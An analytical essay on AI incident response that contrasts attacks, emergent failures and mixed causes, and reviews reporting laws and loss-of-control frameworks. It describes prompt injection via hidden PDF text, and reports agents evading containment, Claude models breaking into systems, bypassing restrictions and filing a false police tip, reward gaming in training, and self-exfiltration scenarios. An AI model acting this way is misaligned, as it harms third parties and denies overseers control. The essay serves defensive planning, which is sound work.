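That September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report describing a large automated sale of futures in an already nervous market and the reactions of other automated traders. On that account, the crash would be an emergent failure. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to move prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much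 his orders contributed, so the crash may have been a mixed-cause incident.

The five-second pause would have been the right step under any of these explanations. But it covered only the futures, and over the next few minutes some individual shares sold for as little as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares in June, three months before its report on the cause. Regulators could therefore improve containment while still investigating, but prosecutors needed evidence of one man's intentions to charge him. A company with a leaking agent can also contain the leak before it finds the cause, although it can't take back an email that a stranger has already read.

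### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A centrifuge doesn't choose its actions, so it won't find another way to spin too fast once engineers have removed Stuxnet from its controller. But OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet after responders had closed the old one. Google repairs outages quickly because a broken system doesn't resist, and that reasoning doesn't apply to some AI failures, even when nobody directed them. For such failures, responders may have to borrow precautions from security, such as protecting the off switch and keeping their notes out of the system's reach.

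Plants also have better instruments for deciding when to stop. An engineer can set a limit for pressure or temperature and know fairly well what happens beyond it. No instrument can measure whether Dana should see a contract, so an automatic pause for the office agent has to rely on rough signs such as an unfamiliar address. It will miss some leaks and hold up some legitimate work. Designers of a refinery's safety system also work out in advance how to bring the process to rest. The safe state for an agent is less clear, because stopping it halfway through a task can leave damaged records.

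Learning from incidents may be slower or faster with AI than in other industries. Hollnagel observes that organisations learn best from events that are frequent and somewhat similar, and if a company changes models every few months, last year's lessons may no longer apply. But the company can also run the office agent through the same request a hundred times in a copy of the system, whereas the Saudi plant could not repeat its June shutdown to see what would happen.

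The three incidents are also a biased sample. People still discuss them because investigators found malware in two and a manipulator in the third. An attack that never aroused suspicion is still listed as a broken part in some plant's maintenance records, and nobody knows how often that happens.

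## What has to differ once the system has been contained?

The Saudi plant needed a diagnosis before it could restart safely, and much the same is true of an AI system. The company can hold the office agent's email without knowing why the contracts leaked, but it can't remove the cause without some idea of what it was.

### Removing an attacker

After Monday's leak, the company has to assume that the white text in the PDF was only the part of the attack it noticed. Besides removing the PDF and closing the route it used, the company should replace every password and key that the agent could read, because the attacker may have taken any of them along with the contracts. It should replace them after removing any intruder, who could otherwise steal the new ones too.

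Responders next search for hidden access. On an ordinary server, they look for extra accounts and scheduled programs that would let the intruder return. An agent has more hiding places, including its memory, standing instructions, installed tools and notes it has passed to other agents. If the PDF made the agent save a note to copy all future contracts to an outside address, deleting the PDF would not remove the note.

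*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory so that investigators can find this kind of tampering. It adds that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually.

The last step is to check the data and the weights. The developer can replace an altered model file with the approved one, but after data poisoning, the developer needs a version of the model from before the tampering or a new one trained without the poisoned examples. The developer also has to clean the dataset, or the next training run will reintroduce the problem.

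### Repairing a system that failed on its own

None of this would help after Thursday's leak. The agent had permission to send email, the address book was accurate, and a colleague would probably have understood the request. The company could make the agent ask which Dana the employee meant, stop it from sending confidential attachments to outsiders, or ask the developer to train it to check more often. Any of these might have prevented the leak, so there isn't a single flaw to patch. Restricting the agent's permissions is probably the best place to start, because it works even when the agent's judgement is poor.

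A developer has more to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two repairs to its training. In February, the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks before continuing. With the rollback alone, the model would have learned the same habits again.

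By April, the company was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring systems a model learns from) faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scores a model could get by cheating.

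Anthropic later tested how much harm such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause this behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they caused any particular incident, because a normal training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones.

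### When there are two causes

When an attack and the system's own failure combine to cause an incident, the repairs for either one alone leave part of the problem unfixed. This can happen when a coding assistant invents a package name and a programmer installs malware that an attacker has published under that name.

| What the company does | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the malware, replaces stolen passwords and reports the package | This attack | An assistant that will invent other names, which other attackers can register |
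| Limits the assistant to an approved list of packages | Future invented names | Malware on the programmer's computer and passwords in the attacker's hands |

A company that has found the malware may be especially likely to stop investigating, because it has a culprit and a plausible account of what happened.

Incidents without an attacker can also have two causes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open, and the models had been told they had none. Closing the connection and correcting the instructions would repair the faulty setup that gave the models this opportunity, but Claude Mythos 5's recklessness needed a separate repair. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, the model still took offensive actions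 while acknowledging that they were more likely to do real harm.

### Evidence for a restart

IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an early guide from an association of privacy professionals, lists the same recovery steps for attacks and unintended outputs. Its advice to test the repaired system for the original harm and measure its performance is sound in both cases. However, the steps don't include checking whether an intruder still has access, and a system can pass a performance test even if one does.

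| | After an attack | After an emergent failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is gone | The way in is closed, and old credentials no longer work | Repeating the original request many times no longer produces the failure |
| Nothing similar remains | A search finds no other access, and data and weights match trusted copies | Tests in new situations don't produce related failures |
| Somebody would notice a return | Alerts cover the attacker's known methods and accounts | Monitoring covers the behaviour in forms other than the original one |

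After a mixed-cause incident, the team needs the evidence in both columns. If it can't establish the cause, it probably needs both as well, or it must restart the system with tighter limits and accept some risk.

Tests are much more useful after an emergent failure than after an attack. If an agent fails independently in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n test runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 clean runs would give the company reasonable confidence that its office agent misdirects fewer than one email in 1,000. At 1,000 emails a week, the agent could still misdirect about one a week.

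The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work. If all 3,000 tests involve two people named Dana, the company has learned little about how the agent handles two customers with similar company names. Tests would probably miss a backdoor too, so after an attack the company needs to know where the model, the data and the agent's memory came from, however well the agent performs.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI restarted

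Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of emergent failure on real websites. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. It also submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

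According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a Philadelphia police tip form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

At least three things need repair. Anthropic says most of the cases arose from models' tendency to work around a restriction when they can't complete a task, and it is changing its training to make this less likely. But the task seems to have contributed as much to the tip as that tendency did, since a model that must perform tasks on random pages will eventually reach one where a made-up submission does harm. Permission to submit forms on live sites was another weakness.

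Anthropic's immediate step was broader than any of these repairs. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The new tools blocked every case in the report, which is a necessary test but a fairly easy one, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Before restoring access, it would be more useful to test the tools on behaviour that nobody has described to their designers.

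OpenAI has restarted work twice under new conditions. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, while the company used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring, one of the conditions for restarting, takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

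On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed both on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the conditions that now apply. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

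During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

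Most of these conditions limit what a model can do if it misbehaves again, and they don't depend on the cause. Neither does the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. This is sensible when a company can't fully explain a model's behaviour, and eleven days is a short time to find an explanation. But stronger containment doesn't eradicate the cause, so a company that restarts on this basis should expect the behaviour to return and say so in its safety case. Otherwise, a future reviewer may take the restart as a sign that somebody fixed the model.

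### Telling the people affected

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police had not known about it, and The Business Times reported that they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Part of the delay arose because Anthropic, which began reviewing transcripts in July, looked first for severe security incidents and only later widened the search to milder cases. This is a reasonable way to find the worst harm quickly, but people affected by lesser harm have to wait. They may also be unable to discover it themselves, because a form submitted by an agent looks much like anyone else's. Rijo notes that in another case, the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic.

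A first notice doesn't need to include the cause. The police needed to know that the tip was false, when it arrived and how to find it. They could have acted on this without knowing why Claude wrote the tip.

The cause does affect what the company asks of the recipient. After Thursday's leak, it can phone Dana at the customer, explain the mistake and ask her to delete the contracts. Monday's leak went to an attacker, who is unlikely to agree to such a request, so the company should assume somebody will use the information and warn everyone named in it. It should also tell the supplier, preferably by phone in case the attacker can read the supplier's email, that someone may have tampered with its files.

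Accidents can also call for secrecy. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations partly to avoid exposing weaknesses that Claude had found in their systems. Once an agent has found a weakness, a public account of the accident could help an attacker. Responders should therefore tell the system's owner promptly, but they can withhold the technical details from the public until the owner has fixed the weakness.

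### What reporting laws require

Incident reporting laws differ more in which harms they cover than in how they treat the cause. This table compares five sets of rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the report give a cause? | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Not separately, but it must explain why the incident qualifies | Covered, and the report must say if internal use was involved |
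| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | It must link the AI system to the harm; the provider then investigates | Generally not covered |
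| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed | Doubtful before a model reaches the market |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Severe disruption or financial loss for an organisation in a covered sector, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | The warning says whether a malicious act is suspected; the final report gives the likely cause | Covered if they disrupt the organisation's systems |

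SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover companies that develop the largest models, so neither would apply to the company that merely uses an office agent. NIS2 works through national laws, which member states were supposed to adopt by October 2024.

Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the duty to report under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The code of practice is voluntary, but the underlying duty, in Article 55 of the same law, binds providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

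Only NIS2 requires an early opinion, within 24 hours, about whether there was an attacker. That may be enough time to find planted text in a log but not to rule out a backdoor. The company only has to report whether it suspects an attack, not prove it. If it puts the chance of an attack at 22%, as in the earlier example, it could report that it has not excluded a malicious act and correct or confirm this in the later notices.

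California's SB 53 partly divides incidents by cause, with separate reporting triggers for stolen weights and loss of control. Both require that somebody died or was hurt. The trigger for deception instead requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore suffer a serious break-in, or lose control of an agent that damages another company, without having to report it under SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

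The European rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties under Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, but an unreleased model carried out most of the activity in the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to require companies to publish their agents' traces, including what the engineers asked for. That would give victims much better evidence, although a full trace could reveal unpatched weaknesses.

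Article 73 also affects eradication. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. Retraining a model or wiping an agent's memory might do that. Providers should keep an untouched copy, whether they suspect an attack or the system's own failure.

None of the four sets of AI rules would apply to either of the office agent's leaks, since nobody was hurt and the company did not develop the model. The most relevant law for this fairly typical incident is the EU's general data protection law, which might apply if the contracts contained personal data. Its definition of a breach includes both accidental and unlawful disclosure, so the company would normally have the same 72 hours to tell the regulator after an attack as after a mistake.

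### What a report on an agent should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues based their recommendations on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The experts appear to be the paper's co-authors, so the recommendations are a considered joint opinion rather than the results of a survey. Nobody has yet tested whether reports that follow the recommendations help investigators.

They argue that a report on an agent has to describe a sequence, while a report on an ordinary AI system can often describe one input and one output. The agent report should include the messages, the written reasoning, the source of any outside data and changes to the agent's memory. It should also distinguish what the agent was able to do from what it did. An agent might have permission to use twenty tools but use only two, or be designed to work with human approval but run for days without it.

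The report should also record who gave the agent its task and whose permissions it was using. If one agent passes a job to another, the fault may lie with the original request, the second agent, its data or a tool. These records would help investigators with either of the office agent's leaks. But Pustozerova and colleagues say that security reports need more information about the attacker than safety reports do, so a shared form would still need an extra section for attacks.

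Reports create their own risks. An attacker who knows what a company logs can design an attack that leaves little trace, or cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information. A compromised agent may alter the logs, and an agent that helps write the report may leak what it reads. The paper therefore recommends storing records so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and deciding separately what to keep and what to disclose.

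### Blameless review and secrecy

In a blameless review, staff examine how the organisation made a mistake likely, and managers promise not to punish the person who made it. This makes people more willing to admit errors, and investigators often need those admissions. Anthropic, for example, found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A reviewer who expected to lose their job over this would have good reason not to admit it.

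A company investigating an attack may need to keep the review to a few people. The intruder could be reading the notes, the evidence may have to be admissible in court, and one of the employees taking part could be the attacker. Promising that nobody will be punished also makes little sense if an employee poisoned the training data.

EU aviation law offers a workable answer to part of this problem. It requires staff to report certain safety events, protects those who do and requires identifying details to be removed from their reports. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI incidents. The aviation rules don't protect wilful misconduct, so an airline can promise fair treatment before it knows the cause. An AI company could do the same, as long as staff know that the promise covers mistakes but not sabotage.

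Much of the remaining conflict is about when to share findings. After an attack, investigators can write down what happened while memories are fresh but share it widely only once the intruder is out. After an emergent failure, there is usually more reason to share early, because other teams may be running the same model. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and began introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. Such a process would be of little use if staff had to rule out an attacker before warning colleagues.

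Lawyers may restrict a review even when nobody attacked the system. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve documents. Even if managers promise not to dismiss someone for a candid account, they can't guarantee that a prosecutor will never read it.

Separate versions of the report would help with both problems. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident, and courts. After the office agent's leaks, investigators could keep the full logs, including the contracts, while the rest of the staff received a timeline of what the agent did and what people decided.

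## Does the division hold when the AI itself works against its operators?

After Thursday's leak, the company could limit the office agent's permissions without expecting it to look for a way round the limit. Responders can't always rely on this, because an AI system might hide what it is doing, behave better when it appears to be under test, or find another route when somebody closes the first. The failure is still emergent if no outsider directed it, but responders face a system that reacts to them, much as an intruder would.

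The October guidance on control incidents puts confused and defiant agents in the same class. Gruetzemacher separates them and chooses the containment method based on which kind of agent is involved. He uses "adversarial" to describe the AI, not a hacker, so both of his categories are types of emergent failure.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework is for catastrophes. He uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

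If people cannot regain control of the AI, a response plan is no use, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Gruetzemacher wants these to rest on physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable system couldn't argue or hack its way past. For instance, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation, and power plants could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override. Enough of these safeguards would make regaining control possible, though extremely difficult, in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't be.

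He divides the extremely costly cases by cause into adversarial ones, in which the AI intends to undermine human control, and accidental ones, which arise from how systems and institutions fit together.

He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which trip automatically, disconnect the systems that are driving each other, and reset quickly once somebody has investigated. For adversaries, he recommends escalating through increasingly severe steps, an approach borrowed from nuclear crisis doctrine. Officials authorise each step at a higher level than the last and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

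His reason is that an intelligent adversary adapts and works against the response, whereas accidental dynamics "cease when systemic coupling is broken". The Flash Crash fits his description of accidental dynamics, since the five-second halt interrupted automated traders that were reacting to each other.

Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much damage the incident justifies doing to infrastructure.

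| Class | Limit of the response | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Escalation (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disruption of a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
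| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, even at the price of catastrophic damage |

Containment only has to stop the AI from operating freely. Gruetzemacher adds a separate stage, threat neutralisation, before anyone lifts the containment measures, because otherwise the danger may return at nearly its original strength. After an accident, this might mean switching off whatever let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove, since it might have left dormant copies elsewhere or deceive the people checking it. The surest remedy is to replace the affected equipment or leave some measures in place indefinitely, though he doubts anyone would choose this short of a near-existential disaster.

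He also wants societies to prepare for the damage their own response would do, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. Leaders who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to. This preparation helps whatever the cause of the incident.

### Cases that don't fit

Gruetzemacher's reason doesn't hold for all of his own examples. One of his accidental scenarios is "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years and gradually lose both the skills to do without it and the institutions to oversee it. A circuit breaker would cut off the AI without restoring those skills, so a hospital whose staff could no longer do the AI's work would have no way to get it done. The hospital would need to withdraw the AI in planned stages over months, with a person approving each stage.

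The reverse problem arises in an adversarial scenario that he calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short time when a capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers they can identify. A response that needs authorisation at successively higher levels could easily miss that window, and an automatic cut-off might be the only measure fast enough.

The framework seems to tie together two choices that responders could make separately, whether to start a measure automatically and whether to reset it quickly. The first depends on how fast the harm is growing and how much damage a false alarm would do, and the second depends on what the source of the harm will do next. A cut-off can trip automatically and still stay in place until people have checked the system, which would suit the escape scenario better than either of Gruetzemacher's packages.

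He goes some way towards this himself. He advises AI developers to build internal circuit breakers as the earliest defence, and says systems should restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a breaker trips. He generally opposes circuit breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, but allows them, at extreme thresholds, for both kinds of incident if people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

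The July 2026 incident is also a difficult case for Gruetzemacher's reasoning. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service, it broke the link its agents were using to coordinate, but within about a day they set up a new message board and continued coordinating. Yet the agents were mainly trying to satisfy a test, so it is doubtful that they were "intentionally" undermining human control in his sense.

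His closest category is probably "emergent autonomous dynamics", in which AI systems coordinate in ways that resemble adversarial action but come from complexity rather than strategy. He had in mind systems much more deeply embedded in infrastructure than OpenAI's test agents. He classes the category as accidental, which suggests using a circuit breaker and a quick reset, but roughly that response failed when OpenAI tried it first in July.

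Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds of incident overlap. His framework leaves out detection and verification, but he argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is hard to accept when the plan's first step is to determine whether an AI is acting intentionally. He concedes that telling the two kinds apart during detection is very important and that he doesn't explain how. Investigators often have to judge an agent's aims from its own written reasoning, which a system hiding its aims could make misleading.

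### What a wrong classification would cost

The two possible mistakes do different kinds of damage, and the balance between them changes with the class of incident.

| Class | An adversarial AI treated as an accident | An accident treated as an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reset puts it back to work, and it may avoid the same cut-off next time | The operator loses a system, or at most a data centre, while investigators check it |
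| 1 | It regains network access and may spread to equipment that the authorities can't reach | Networks or cloud services stay off for days longer than necessary, and supply chains suffer |
| 2 | It resumes when power and networks return, possibly with no second chance to stop it | People go without power, food, water or medical care when a short interruption would have been enough |

Suppose that responders have already stopped the system and must decide whether to reset it now or wait until they have verified that it is safe. Let H be the cost of waiting, L the loss if the system resumes its harmful behaviour, and p the probability that it would. Waiting is better when

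p·L > H, or L > H/p

Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify a class of containment should be of the same order as the damage the containment would do. As a rule for waiting, this works only if responders are nearly certain that the harm would resume. If they put the chance at 20%, the damage from resumed harm would have to be at least five times the damage from containment.

That condition is easy to meet at Class 0. If a company loses $10,000 a day without one agent and checking it takes five days, H is $50,000. At p = 20%, waiting is then worthwhile if the agent could do more than $250,000 of damage. A developer can usually afford to treat an unexplained incident of this size as adversarial without determining whether it is. OpenAI did much the same later in July, when it locked the prototype away.

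A correct diagnosis would probably matter most in Class 1. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, so waiting is very harmful, but a hurried reset could let an adversarial system spread beyond reach. His framework helps least here, because it covers what to do after the diagnosis but not how long to keep a country's networks off while making one.

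At Class 2, the calculation becomes easy to abuse. Anyone who sets L at human extinction can justify shutting down the power grid on very weak evidence. Gruetzemacher therefore requires verification with extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political level, although he admits that this confidence may take time to reach.

The measures may also fail. Vermeer (2025), a RAND researcher, concludes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He considers specialised AI programs for hunting it down speculative and sees a risk that people would lose control of those too. If a measure works with probability q, the condition becomes L > H/(p·q). With p at 20% and q at 50%, the loss must exceed ten times H instead of five. Vermeer adds that countries acting alone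 and at short notice would take serious risks and probably not do enough. This is a good reason to agree on the extreme measures in advance.

### Plans based on severity or reach

Other proposals for loss of control put less weight on cause. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) accept two triggers: misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", such as a software error. They note that misuse or an attacker's input might produce either one, but leave those routes aside. They instead grade events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

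One taxonomy divides loss of control into three grades. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. In "strict" loss of control, the harm is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

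score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 stands for a loss of $550 trillion. Bounded loss of control starts at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that the US government had used for counting a cyberattack on data as a national event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict.

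Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't separate the two. An AI that does $10 billion of damage in an hour and then stops when someone shuts it down needs a very different response from one that does little harm but can't be removed. They list such cases as a subject for future research. Responders would also have trouble using the dollar boundary during an incident, because the final cost is one of the last things they would learn.

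The playbook gives more practical advice on prevention. It recommends limiting where an organisation uses an AI system, which tools and connections the system has (its affordances), and what it may do with them (its permissions). The office agent's connection to the mail server is an affordance, and its authority to email outsiders is a permission. These limits help with both misalignment and malfunction. But Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to weaken them, and suggest that future systems may persuade people to grant more access. They also recommend emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but they don't describe what the plans should contain.

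In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They find no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. They warn that containment may fail if the AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices. Their advice therefore depends mainly on severity and on how much responders can still control.

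According to Gruetzemacher, RAND's second report of 2025, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that planning is urgent and outlines the institutions and governance it would need. That work comes before any choice between containment methods. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a "robot insurgency" exercise four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. The participants prioritized rapid technical analysis, resilient infrastructure and a plan made beforehand. Their wish for rapid analysis suggests that officials facing such a decision would want a diagnosis, even if their plan required them to act without one.

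The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, comes closest to asking whether people can still correct the system. Gruetzemacher describes its 2026 framework, by Whittlestone and Hobbs, as setting out three conditions for loss of control: misalignment, incorrigibility (the system resists correction) and empowerment (it has the means to act). The framework is a threat model, not a response plan, but it could help responders decide which condition to address. They can often take away an AI's access during an emergency, though they may be unable to change its goals.

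Ministers also need the legal authority to order a shutdown, whether the cause is an attack or the system's own failure. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports the centre's September 2025 finding that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. The same warning covered disruption of infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. A second 2026 report from the centre examines gaps in how the government handles loss of control.

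The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) grades reach on a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 when control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised. The level rises with the system's spread, concealment and harm, and when corrective measures stop working. Responders can observe some of this directly, for example by revoking a password and checking whether the activity stops. Concealment is harder to judge, for the same reason that intent is hard to judge.

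*Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people have control at several levels and can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at higher ones. An office agent might ignore an instruction to stop, but the company could still cancel its password, and if that failed, the cloud provider could shut down the machine. A plan based on reach would list these levels and name someone who can act at each.

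| Proposal | What the response mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | Cause, then severity |
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Severity, and the resources the AI already controls |
| Boudreaux and colleagues (RAND) | No containment rule; institutional preparation comes first |
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo Research) | Severity and persistence |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | No containment rule, but correction and access are among its conditions |
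| Institute for Security and Technology | Severity, spread, concealment and whether correction still works |

### Adaptation as the dividing line

Gruetzemacher treats adversaries separately because they adapt. By that reasoning, responders could instead sort incidents by whether the source of the harm adapts to countermeasures, regardless of whether that source is a person, a criminal group or an AI. Responders would then group some attacks with ordinary faults and some emergent failures with intrusions.

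| | Doesn't adapt to the response | Adapts to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A planted PDF whose author has moved on | An intruder who watches the repair and returns by another route |
| No attacker | An agent that picks the wrong Dana, or a loop that retries a failed call | An agent that finds a new route to the internet after staff close the old one |

For both cases on the left, responders can fix the fault, test the fix and restart. On the right, they need to keep the containment in place for longer, hide their plans from the system they are containing, and expect it to try another route when they close one. This rule would have given responders reason in early July to keep OpenAI's agents off after the agents first got round their restrictions, even without knowing why they had done it.

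Adaptation is also easier to observe than intent. Responders can block one route and watch for attempts on others without deciding whether an AI "wants" to escape, or whether an unknown intruder is a criminal or somebody else's AI agent. This approach would have suited Hugging Face, which had to respond before it knew what was attacking it.

Responders see adaptation only after they have tried a countermeasure, so adaptation can't guide their first one. It can guide the decision to reset, but a patient intruder might wait for that decision, and so might an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test. A week without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the source can't adapt. Gruetzemacher's focus on intention has an advantage here, because responders could find good evidence that a system was scheming before it changed its behaviour.

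It is also hard to say how much adaptation should count. Developers train agents to try another method when the first one fails, so an agent that switches to a second website after an error is usually doing its job. A more relevant sign is that the agent works around a restriction after the operator has made clear it is deliberate. Some sources adapt only as a group. An attacker who registered one invented package name may never return, but others can register new names.

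A company could avoid part of the timing problem by asking in advance whether each system could adapt. A fixed program that sorts invoices can't look for another way to send them, but an agent that writes code, keeps notes and has several passwords can. The company could record this beside each system's permissions and require a longer hold for systems that can adapt. It would have to assume that an unidentified outsider can adapt too.

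The burden would fall mostly on the companies with the most capable agents. Nearly all their systems would qualify for the longer hold, even after harmless mistakes, and engineers who lose days to every false alarm may raise the thresholds. Those companies would need a quick way to release an agent under tighter limits, such as read-only access and no outside connections, while the investigation continued.
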